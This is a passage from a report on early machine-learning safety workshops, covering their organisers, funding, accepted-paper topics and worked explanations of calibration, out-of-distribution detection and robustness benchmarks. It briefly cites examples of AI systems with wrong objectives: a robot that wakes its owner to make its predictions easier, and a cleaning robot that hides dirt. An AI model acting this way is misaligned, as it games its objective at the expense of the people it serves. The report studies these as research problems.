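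At least four papers accepted for the Control workshop had an organiser among their authors. One of these, on helping an agent adapt safely from logged data, had nine authors, including two organisers and four members of the programme committee, which reviews submissions. This does not mean that they reviewed their own work. Balakrishna and colleagues required anonymous submissions, although reviewers in such a small field can often guess who wrote a paper.

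The UDL workshops shared no organisers with the Decision or Control workshops. Researchers who studied confidence and those who studied safe decisions therefore planned their meetings separately, even though a safe decision often depends on a good estimate of confidence. Some people spoke at both groups' workshops, including Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, who spoke at the Decision workshop in 2019 and at UDL in 2020.

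None of the organisers of the 2021 ICLR workshop organised any of the other six workshops. Two of them, Bo Li and Dawn Song, had a paper at the ICLR workshop with Hendrycks, "Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents". Hendrycks was therefore working on how agents should behave the same year he helped to organise UDL, whose call did not include that topic.

### Reviewers and speakers

The website for the SafeML workshop at ICLR 2019 thanked 44 reviewers by name (it listed Ian Goodfellow twice). Thirty worked at universities or public research institutes, 13 at company laboratories and one at both. The company figure includes three reviewers from OpenAI, although a nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. Seven reviewers, including the one with two employers, worked at DeepMind, more than at any other institution.

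The reviewers' research areas were unusually varied for such a small meeting. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Rohin Shah of UC Berkeley worked on alignment. Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini and Anish Athalye worked on adversarial examples, and Solon Barocas, Niki Kilbertus and Nina Grgić-Hlača worked on fairness. Someone submitting a paper on reward hacking could therefore expect the organisers to have a reviewer who understood it. The list does not show who reviewed which paper or how harshly.

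Five people also provided emergency reviews, which organisers need when a reviewer drops out or a paper has too few reviews. Three of them, Ray Jiang, Christina Heinze-Deml and Andrew Trask, were organisers. Including the emergency reviewers, the workshop had 47 reviewers and about 100 attendees.

SafeML's organisers also divided the invited talks evenly. Krakovna reported one for each category, given by Hadfield-Menell (specification), Goodfellow (robustness) and Cynthia Rudin (assurance). Alignment therefore had a third of the invited talks, a larger share than at any of the later workshops whose programmes this report describes.

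The Decision workshop's nine invited speakers came mostly from control, statistics and optimisation. Eight worked at universities and one, Dimitar Filev, at Ford. One of the five invited speakers at UDL 2021 was Dustin Tran, who worked at Google Brain with two of the organisers and had already taught a tutorial with them. An organiser's professional contacts can determine who is invited to speak, although Tran was also an obvious choice for a workshop on uncertainty.

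Alignment researchers had a small but visible part in the Control workshop. Its organisers named AI safety as one of six fields they hoped to connect, which also included robotics and operations research. Shah, who had reviewed for SafeML, gave one of the six invited talks. Hadfield-Menell joined Petrik, Mannor, Tomlin and two others on the panel recorded as NeurIPS's *Safe RL Panel Discussion* (2021), and later teamed with Aleksandra Faust in a debate against Animesh Garg and Emma Brunskill. The organisers could have invited control theorists instead, so these invitations are better evidence of interest in alignment than a line in a call for papers.

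### Sponsors and grants

Direct sponsorship was modest wherever the amount is known. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was an early sponsor, and helped pay for the 2016 NIPS workshop that Weller and Hadfield-Menell organised. CSER wanted such workshops to "embed safety in the wider field" and to give researchers a place to publish. Krakovna thanked SafeML's sponsors but did not name them. Google and DeepMind, which employed two of the organisers of UDL 2019, paid for travel awards there, but ICML did not state the amount. Travel awards affect who can attend, especially among students, and probably have less effect on the choice of topics.

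Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave money to the two ICLR workshops of 2020 and 2021 and filed both grants under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It recommended $3,500 for best-paper awards at "Towards Trustworthy ML" in 2020. It later dated this support to May 2020, after the workshop on 26 April. The money could have influenced what people submitted only if the organisers had advertised the prizes in advance.

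Open Philanthropy recommended $3,000 for the 2021 workshop on security and safety. According to ICLR (2021), the grant paid for a best-paper award of $1,000, an honourable mention of $500 and 25 free conference registrations. If it covered nothing else, the registrations came to $60 each. The best-paper award went to a method for federated learning, in which many devices train models together without pooling their data. The honourable mention went to RobustBench, a standard test of defences against adversarial examples. Neither paper was about the long-term problems that the funder's category for the grant suggests.

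Open Philanthropy's grants to individual researchers were far larger. The table lists ten, most of which Open Philanthropy described as supporting adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

| Researcher | University | Amount | Role at the 2021 ICLR workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | – |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | – |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | – |
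| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Organiser |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Invited speaker |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Invited speaker |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | – |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Co-author of RobustBench |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Organiser |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Invited speaker |

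The ten grants add up to about $3.2 million, almost 500 times the $6,500 that Open Philanthropy gave to the two workshops. Most were for three years. The figures come from Open Philanthropy's own grant pages, including those for Tübingen, Tsipras and Kolter, with two exceptions. Jia's figure comes from Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021), and Santurkar's comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, a copy of the funder's record. The total is approximate because Open Philanthropy sometimes revised its amounts, as it did for Raghunathan in 2023. It leaves out later grants, such as $114,000 to Xie's laboratory for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students, which was 38 times the size of the grant for the workshop Xie had helped to organise.

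Two of the workshop's seven organisers and three of its nine invited speakers were among the ten recipients, and together received about $1.34 million. Xie's first grant came in January 2021, four months before the workshop. Open Philanthropy noted when it renewed Raghunathan's support that her first grant came in August, so it could not have been a reason for inviting her in May. The funder and the organisers may have picked the same people because they were leading researchers in the field.

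Catherine Olsson was a link between the funder and the workshops. ICLR listed her as a speaker and panellist for SafeML in 2019, when she worked on security at Google Brain. She later investigated grants for Open Philanthropy, including those to Song, Xie and Wagner. In May 2021 she was on a panel with Raghunathan and two other speakers at the workshop Open Philanthropy, then her employer, had sponsored. She had a say in who received grants, but there is no evidence that she or Open Philanthropy chose the workshops' topics.

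These grants could have encouraged researchers to present work on adversarial examples as safety research, but they cannot explain why so many already did so in 2019. SafeML received its many submissions on adversarial examples almost two years before Xie's grant. Another grant, $1,111,000 for Jacob Steinhardt's group at UC Berkeley to work on robustness, value learning and other subjects, also came too late. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates it to December 2019.

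## What the accepted papers were about

SafeML 2019 has the fullest record of accepted papers of any of these workshops. Six weeks after the meeting, Krakovna published a count of its 35 accepted papers by topic. The last column of the table shows, for each topic in that count, the closest of the eleven topics in the call for papers.

| Krakovna's topic | Papers | Closest topic in the call |
|---|---|---|
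| Adversarial examples | 14 | Worst-case robustness |
| Interpretability | 5 | Interpretability |
| Long-term safety or value alignment | 5 | Reward hacking, safe exploration, or none |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 | Safe exploration |
| Other robustness | 3 | Adaptation |
| Fairness | 2 | Fairness |
| Verification | 2 | Verification |
| Privacy | 1 | Privacy |

Adversarial examples took up two fifths of the programme. Three of the eleven invited topics (side effects, monitoring and interruptibility) seem to have produced no accepted papers, since no title on the workshop's list mentions them. Preference learning, which Krakovna included under specification in her report, does not appear in any title either.

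Titles are an imperfect guide to content. The paper by Krueger and colleagues described a robot that disrupts its owner by waking them to make a prediction easier, but its subject is the robot's incentives. Several other papers proposed ways to detect altered or unfamiliar inputs, which an operator could use for monitoring. No paper came similarly close to covering interruptibility, which only the SafeML organisers had asked for by name.

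### The five long-term papers

Krakovna's long-term group was more mixed than you would expect from its label. Krueger and colleagues wrote about hidden incentives, and Ryan Carey wrote about a way to limit specification gaming. Vanessa Kosoy's paper was about an agent that hands some decisions to an adviser to avoid traps, and Zac Kenton and colleagues studied how agents avoid catastrophes in unfamiliar grid worlds. Only the first two dealt mainly with objectives that differ from what the designer wants. Another organiser could reasonably have put the other two under safe reinforcement learning, which would then have had five papers instead of three, leaving three instead of five in the long-term group.

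The fifth paper, "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private companies. Developers could choose their regulator, but the government would oversee the market in which regulators competed. Clark and Hadfield argued that this would let regulation work across borders and keep up with the technology better than if governments wrote every rule themselves. Hadfield, who was also a SafeML reviewer, had compared reward functions to contracts at the 2017 alignment workshop.

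Suppose the maker of a cleaning robot had to hire such a regulator. One regulator might test robots in simulated homes and another might analyse accident reports, and the maker would choose the one that suited its product. But a regulator that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to be lenient. The government would therefore need to notice when a regulator lets dangerous robots through, which requires some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

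None of the eleven topics in SafeML's call covered regulation, so the reviewers were willing to accept a paper outside the list. Excluding that paper, the workshop had four technical papers on long-term safety, or 11% of the total.

### Submissions and selection

According to Krakovna's figures, half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers that the workshop accepted. The other half of the submissions produced the remaining 16, so the acceptance rate for papers on adversarial examples was 14/16, or 0.875, of the rate for the rest. This rough comparison suggests that the programme had so many papers on adversarial examples because researchers submitted many, not because reviewers preferred them.

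Papers on adversarial examples therefore did slightly worse in review than other near-term papers. The gap is too small to mean much, since one more acceptance in the first group and one fewer in the second would have closed it, and "half" is a rounded figure. But these results do rule out a strong preference for adversarial examples among the reviewers, and the submissions were already skewed toward that topic before review.

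The same test is impossible for long-term papers because Krakovna did not report how many people submitted them. The reviewers accepted five, which could be almost all of the submissions or a minority of them.

The organisers had more control over the talks and corrected some of the imbalance by choosing one contributed talk for each of their three categories. Krueger spoke on specification, Avraham Ruderman on worst-case failures of agents, and Beomsu Kim on why training against adversarial examples makes a network easier to interpret. One of the five long-term papers got a talk, compared with two of the 30 near-term papers. Kim's talk was the one for assurance, but his paper could equally count as work on adversarial examples.

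Some of the work missing from SafeML appeared at other workshops. CSER's *SafeAI 2019* (2019), the programme for a separate workshop that year, lists a paper on minimising the negative side effects of an agent's plans. *Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2019), a workshop also held at ICLR, aimed to find ways to detect and correct systematic mistakes before deployment, which overlaps with what SafeML called monitoring. Three of its six organisers, Julius Adebayo, Sarah Tan and Jacob Steinhardt, also reviewed for SafeML. Researchers with a paper on diagnosing faulty models could submit to either ICLR workshop, so SafeML's lack of papers on monitoring is weak evidence that nobody was working on it.

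Counting papers by topic can understate how many alignment researchers took part. Hadfield-Menell, for example, gave the invited talk on value alignment and co-authored an accepted paper on adversarial training.

### The UDL posters of 2020 and 2021

The UDL workshops were much larger. ICML's *Poster Session* lists 140 posters for 2020, four times SafeML's total, and 109 for 2021, or 108 after removing a duplicate. The organisers did not publish a breakdown by topic, so the table sorts the posters by title alone, placing each in the first row whose description fits.

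| Group | The title refers to | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Reinforcement learning, planning or game-playing | 4 (3%) | 5 (5%) |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Unfamiliar, anomalous or novel inputs, or open-world recognition | 14 (10%) | 24 (22%) |
| Adversarial | Attacks, data poisoning, adversarial training, or certified or provable robustness | 15 (11%) | 6 (6%) |
| Distribution shift | Shift, new domains, adaptation, corruption, invariance or spurious correlations | 24 (17%) | 15 (14%) |
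| Uncertainty methods | Confidence, calibration, Bayesian methods, ensembles or other estimates of a range of answers | 52 (37%) | 47 (44%) |
| Other | None of these | 31 (22%) | 11 (10%) |

Uncertainty methods were the largest group in both years, even though each title counts only towards the first row it fits and the uncertainty row comes late in the order. A paper on Bayesian networks for detecting unfamiliar inputs, for example, counts as detection. If the uncertainty row came first, its share would rise to about 44% in 2020 and 55% in 2021.

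The classification is least certain for titles that mention robustness without specifying to what. There were 12 of these in 2020, such as "A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness", and two in 2021, all in the last row. If they were all about attacks, the adversarial group would grow to 27 in 2020 and eight in 2021. "Invariance" is also ambiguous. It usually refers to patterns that hold across different environments, but it can also mean that a network's output stays the same when an image is rotated, which has less to do with distribution shift. At least three titles could have either meaning. "Lookahead Adversarial Semantic Segmentation" counts as adversarial because of its wording, although it may have nothing to do with attacks. A few statistical papers, on subjects such as stochastic networks, could move from the last row to the uncertainty row.

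SafeML provides a check on this method, because Krakovna knew the papers and did not rely on their titles for her count. Eleven of the 35 SafeML titles contain "adversarial" or "adversarially", but in one of them, "Fairness GAN", the word refers to two networks that train against each other to generate data. A title search therefore finds at most ten of the 14 papers that Krakovna counted, so the UDL figures for adversarial work are probably too low as well.

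Even so, UDL was a different kind of meeting from SafeML. Only nine of the 248 posters were about agents. As one would expect from the calls for papers, only one title across both years suggests a concern with which goal a system has learned. That paper, "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", was one of the nine.

The calls for papers explain less about the change between the two years. The list of topics stayed almost the same, but the share of posters on detecting unfamiliar inputs more than doubled and the adversarial share roughly halved. The change must therefore have come from the authors or the reviewers. Papers on attacks may have gone instead to the new ICLR workshop on security and safety, which took place eleven weeks before UDL in 2021. But UDL's organisers did not report how many papers they received on each topic, so the test that works for SafeML's near-term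 papers can't be used here.

Two of the 248 titles mention safety, one in each year. The 2020 paper, whose title is a question about whether an AI can tell cats from Covid-19, was about estimating uncertainty from few examples. The 2021 paper compared uses of uncertainty in reinforcement learning. Even at SafeML, a workshop named after safety, only four of 35 titles contain "safe" or "safety", and none of the 14 or so papers on adversarial examples is among them. The organisers still treated those papers as safety research by accepting them.

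No such count is possible for the 2019 Decision workshop because the programme of Ghavamzadeh and colleagues names about 80 poster presenters but gives no titles. The workshop's site, kept by NeurIPS, has abstracts for the nine invited talks. Three were about robots or self-driving cars, two about judging a policy from past data, two about optimisation under uncertainty and one about fair rankings. The ninth, by a speaker from the University of Texas at Austin, was about how a robot can safely imitate a person whose reward function it does not know, and it came closest to value alignment. The organisers chose these speakers, so the talks are weak evidence of what other people submitted.

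### Counts of the wider literature

Other researchers who tried to count all safety papers got totals from about 2,300 to tens of thousands, because they searched different collections and defined safety differently.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its objective should be). They used a map of science built by CSET, the Georgetown policy group, that groups papers by who cites whom. They found 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then checked a random sample of papers from those and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the work seemed relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

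| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% |

One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, made up 72% of the robustness papers. SafeML's programme was therefore typical of robustness research. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017, so by SafeML's extended deadline of 1 March 2019, many researchers had a recent paper on attacks or defences to submit.

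The search terms also made this result more likely. Toner and Acharya took many of their terms from documents that included the DeepMind blog post behind SafeML's three categories. The post listed distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration as robustness problems. Toner and Acharya searched for the last two but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning. None of their keywords referred to uncertainty, calibration or out-of-distribution inputs, the subjects of most UDL posters. A cluster of such papers could have qualified only if enough of them also used another term on the list. Toner and Acharya acknowledged that their method involved judgement, and suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems.

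Reward learning, the area closest to value alignment, was the hardest to define. Much of the work in those clusters aimed to make robots respond better to individual users, and Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit with safety. They also gave two estimates of the relevant share of one cluster of 1,352 papers, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix. The 27% in the table is therefore not a reliable measure of how much safety research dealt with wrong objectives.

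They counted only technical research as safety research, so they would have excluded "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety", which SafeML accepted. They also left a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, out of the total and described it separately, because most of it was not technical research on a particular safety problem.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, used a much broader definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the number of safety articles between 2018 and 2023 at about 45,000, or 2% of all AI research. That is three times the total from Toner and Acharya. Part of the difference comes from the later years, when safety research grew fast, but the two projects also counted different things. ETO trained a model to pick out articles on safety, security and related concerns from their English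 titles and abstracts, and warned that the model sometimes includes articles by mistake. Most UDL papers would probably fall within ETO's definition.

ETO's latest data cover 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. China follows with 6,772, or 12%. In the previous edition the American share was 30%, or about 13,500 articles. The drop probably reflects a change of method rather than a real fall in American output, since the period moved forward by a year while the field was growing. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' employers and a new classification of research fields. Figures from the two editions therefore shouldn't be compared. ETO has also given adversarial machine learning its own page, acknowledging that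 many readers see it as a separate subject.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a systematic review, which means it follows a fixed search procedure that others can repeat. It covers mainly peer-reviewed papers, plus newer work found by following citations. The reviewers asked which risks the research addresses, at any stage from a system's design to its retirement, and what remedies it proposes. They counted governance recommendations as remedies, so "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" fits their definition better than Toner and Acharya's. A review that starts from peer-reviewed and indexed papers will miss most workshop papers unless they were republished elsewhere or found through citations.

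*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used the narrowest definition of safety. A language model read the title and abstract of every paper in the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 and sorted the papers into four classes. The safety class covered misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems, while work on reliability and on fairness went into separate classes. By 2026 the safety class held 2,328 papers, only 66 of them from 2019 to 2021.

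| Year | Safety papers | All papers at the three conferences | Safety papers as a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 1 in 300 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 1 in 141 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 1 in 151 |

By this count, the three conferences together accepted nine safety papers in 2019, a quarter of the number that SafeML accepted in one day. The figures are not directly comparable, because the SafeML organisers treated fairness and every kind of robustness as safety. Counting only Krakovna's five long-term papers, SafeML had a little over half as many as the three main programmes combined, which is still a lot for a meeting of about 100 people. The post describes its omission of workshops as an important limitation.

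Even under this definition, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. Adversarial examples were also prominent in the citation clusters and the main conference programmes, so their prominence at SafeML does not depend on how one organiser sorted papers. The size of the UDL workshops' contribution depends much more on the definition. Nearly all of their 248 posters could count as safety research if safety includes reliability, but very few could if it means misalignment.

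## Tests of confidence and of unfamiliar or corrupted inputs

About 70% of the UDL posters of 2020 and 2021 were on uncertainty methods, out-of-distribution detection or distribution shift. A typical experiment in these areas takes a classifier trained on one dataset, runs it on data that differ in some chosen way, and measures how its accuracy or confidence changes. The datasets were often collections of labelled photographs, such as CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images in ten categories), CIFAR-100 (the same number in 100 categories) and ImageNet (well over a million images in 1,000 categories).

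### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. The researcher sorts N test answers into bins by confidence and compares the two within each bin:

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) × |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|

Here |B_s| is the number of answers in bin s, acc(B_s) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_s) is their average confidence.

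| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08, so the robot's confidence is off by about 8 percentage points on average. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the robot gets 42 of 50 answers right but its confidence implies 47 or 48. Errors in this bin are the most harmful if a person checks only the low-confidence answers, because nobody would catch them.

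Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a useless classifier can get a perfect ECE by ignoring its input. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that answers "7" with confidence 0.1 to every image is right one time in ten, so its ECE is zero. They therefore also reported the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer and penalises such uninformative predictions.

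Like every accuracy figure in this section, ECE also compares predictions with labels that are assumed to be correct, so none of these experiments can reveal a wrong objective like the one that leads the robot to hide dirt.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to detect out-of-distribution inputs uses the classifier's own confidence. A network gives each category i a raw score f_i, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

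p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the probabilities that a classifier's softmax function computes from its category scores. With three categories and scores of 4, 1 and 1, the MSP is 0.91. With scores of 2, 1 and 1, it is 0.58. An operator who sets a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first answer and treat the second input as unfamiliar.

Researchers usually compare detection methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two familiar inputs get confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.7 and 0.4. The unfamiliar input has the lower confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

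AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes comparisons easy but leaves the operator with the harder task of choosing one. Suppose that at some threshold a robot flags 90% of unfamiliar objects and 10% of familiar ones. If one object in 100 is unfamiliar, then among 1,000 objects the robot will flag nine unfamiliar ones and 99 familiar ones. Eleven out of twelve alarms would be false, and the person responding to them may soon start ignoring them.

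In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) applied measures like these to pre-training, which is training a network on a large general dataset before the task of interest. They presented the work at SafeML 2019 and published a full version at ICML the same year. Earlier research had found that pre-training mainly saved time, because networks trained from scratch eventually reached the same accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that pre-training had benefits that accuracy did not measure.

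The pre-trained networks were trained for 100 passes through a shrunken version of ImageNet, then 10 or 20 passes through the target dataset. The comparison networks were trained for 100 passes through the target dataset alone. The unfamiliar inputs included random noise, textures and photographs of places. For calibration, the table gives the root mean square (RMS) error, which squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count more. In the robot example it would be 0.085 instead of 0.080.

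| Target dataset | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pre-trained | RMS calibration error, from scratch | RMS calibration error, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | 8.5% | 4.2% |

The pre-trained networks may have done better because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object as the CIFAR datasets, so they had seen more examples. For Tiny ImageNet, a 200-category subset of ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the overlapping categories from the pre-training data. The calibration error still halved, but the AUROC rose by only 2.1 points. Pre-training on photographs of places also reduced the CIFAR-10 calibration error to 3.1%, almost as low as with ImageNet. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the better calibration, although it may account for part of the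 gain in detection on CIFAR-100.

Pre-training also helped with mislabelled training data. Across 11 levels of mislabelling on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average error from about 29% to 16%. Training longer from scratch on the mislabelled data increased the error, because the network began to memorise the wrong labels.

### The search for a best detection method

By 2021 researchers had proposed many alternatives to MSP, often reporting results on datasets they had chosen themselves. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a UDL paper, compared three well-known methods, MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, under the same conditions. ODIN rescales the scores and slightly alters the input before taking the MSP. The Mahalanobis method uses distance instead of confidence. It measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from the nearest category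 average, allowing for how spread out the categories are. The paper also introduced Pairwise OOD Detection (POD), which measures the distance to stored examples without estimating the spread.

They trained the same type of network on three datasets and tested it with unfamiliar images from seven, which gave 16 usable pairs. No method had access to unfamiliar images in advance. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one method beat another, first with all the training data and then with a tenth of it.

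| Comparison | Wins with all the data | Wins with 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis against MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD against Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis method looked best with all the data but lost to ODIN on 13 pairs when data were scarce, probably because the spread of the categories is hard to estimate from few examples. A team that tested only four or five pairs could have found support for almost any of these methods.

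Tajwar and colleagues also built two artificial datasets to show that the problem was not just the result of a few unlucky choices. The distance-based method had an AUROC of 100% on the first dataset and 32.5% on the second, while MSP had 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Both methods classified the familiar examples perfectly on both datasets.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the cleaning robot tells rubbish from furniture by size, and its training data contain rubbish of up to 10 cm and furniture of 50 to 100 cm. A parked car is so far on the furniture side that the robot labels it furniture with near-certainty. MSP therefore misses it, but a distance-based method flags it because nothing in the training data was that big. A 30 cm cat falls between the two categories, so the robot's confidence is low and MSP flags it. If the training data included one 29 cm stool, though,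 the distance-based method would treat the cat as familiar.

They concluded that the detection problem was too broad, and recommended narrower versions in which methods might perform consistently. One existing proposal was to leave a category out of the training data, then test whether the classifier flags examples of it as unfamiliar. This is closer to what a robot would encounter than a standard test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which roughly amounts to switching from animals to house numbers.

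Researchers have since developed shared benchmarks, including OpenOOD and ImageNet-OOD. These make it harder to pick favourable datasets, but a method that does well on a benchmark may still fail on a new kind of input. The criticism has also become more fundamental, as the title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) suggests. The size example supports that view, because MSP measures how easily the robot can tell rubbish from furniture, while distance-based methods measure how much an object resembles the training data. Neither directly measures whether the object is something other than rubbish or furniture. Four years after the UDL paper, out-of-distribution detection was still an open problem, and researchers disagreed about whether the usual approach could solve it.

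### Corrupted images and deep ensembles

Inputs can also be of a familiar kind but poor quality. Corruption benchmarks test how models handle such inputs by using a program to damage ordinary test images. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, two of the UDL organisers, published in 2019. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, so the original labels remain valid and researchers can measure accuracy and calibration as the damage increases.

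Ovadia and colleagues compared an ordinary network with several methods for producing better confidence estimates. They used 16 types of corruption at five levels of intensity, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Three of the nine co-authors, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Jasper Snoek and Sebastian Nowozin, organised UDL at some point.

Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 1 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.69 instead of 0.91. The researcher picks the T that works best on held-out data from the training distribution. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions from many runs.

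A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose three networks assign the paperweight "rubbish" probabilities of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.25. The average is 0.61, which warns of uncertainty much better than the first network's 0.98. This only works when the networks disagree. If all three have learned that anything on the floor is rubbish, the average will be as overconfident as each of them.

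The table shows the ECE across the damaged test sets. A quarter of the test sets had an error above the upper-quartile figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
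| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles had the clearest advantage on the most heavily corrupted inputs. Five networks provided most of the benefit, and doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the improvement came from averaging rather than size. The drawback is that an ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation as a single network. Lakshminarayanan had co-invented deep ensembles in 2017, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but the team released its code and the models' predictions so that others could check it.

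The most practical finding was that temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary test data and under mild corruption but got much worse as the corruption increased. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the team simulated change by replacing some of the data with random values, it gave a slightly worse Brier score than no correction. A developer who calibrates a model before release and gets a low ECE has therefore learned little about how the model will behave once conditions change.

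Results on easy data were also misleading. Stochastic variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, but the team could not get it to work well on ImageNet. Even ensembles did poorly on a realistic genetics problem, in which the team trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from 60 others. Fewer than 65% of the predictions made with confidence of at least 0.9 were right, even with the best method.

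The bacteria test is a useful check on the tables of ECE values, because somebody chose the 16 corruptions and all of them are easy to program. A model that copes with blur and fog may still fail under a change that nobody thought to include, such as a new camera that distorts colours in an unusual way.

### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data

Another UDL paper, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), examines accuracy instead of confidence. It tests whether a classifier that is more accurate than another on ordinary test data is also more accurate on shifted data. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on both kinds of data.

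They then plotted one accuracy against the other after applying the probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so 98% and 99% are farther apart than 50% and 51%. On these axes, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives the R² of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
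|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs (no pre-training) | Photographs from new camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

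A high R² does not mean that accuracy holds up under the shift, only that the drop is predictable. Miller and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simple mathematical model. There are two categories, each a cloud of points with a centre and a spread σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the points in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the two accuracies then satisfy

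Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

and the error in this approximation shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows. If α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 88%. Both lose accuracy but the better one stays ahead.

The result depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the classifier. If an attacker who knows the model chooses the most damaging direction, the linear relationship no longer holds. This is one reason adversarial examples need separate tests.

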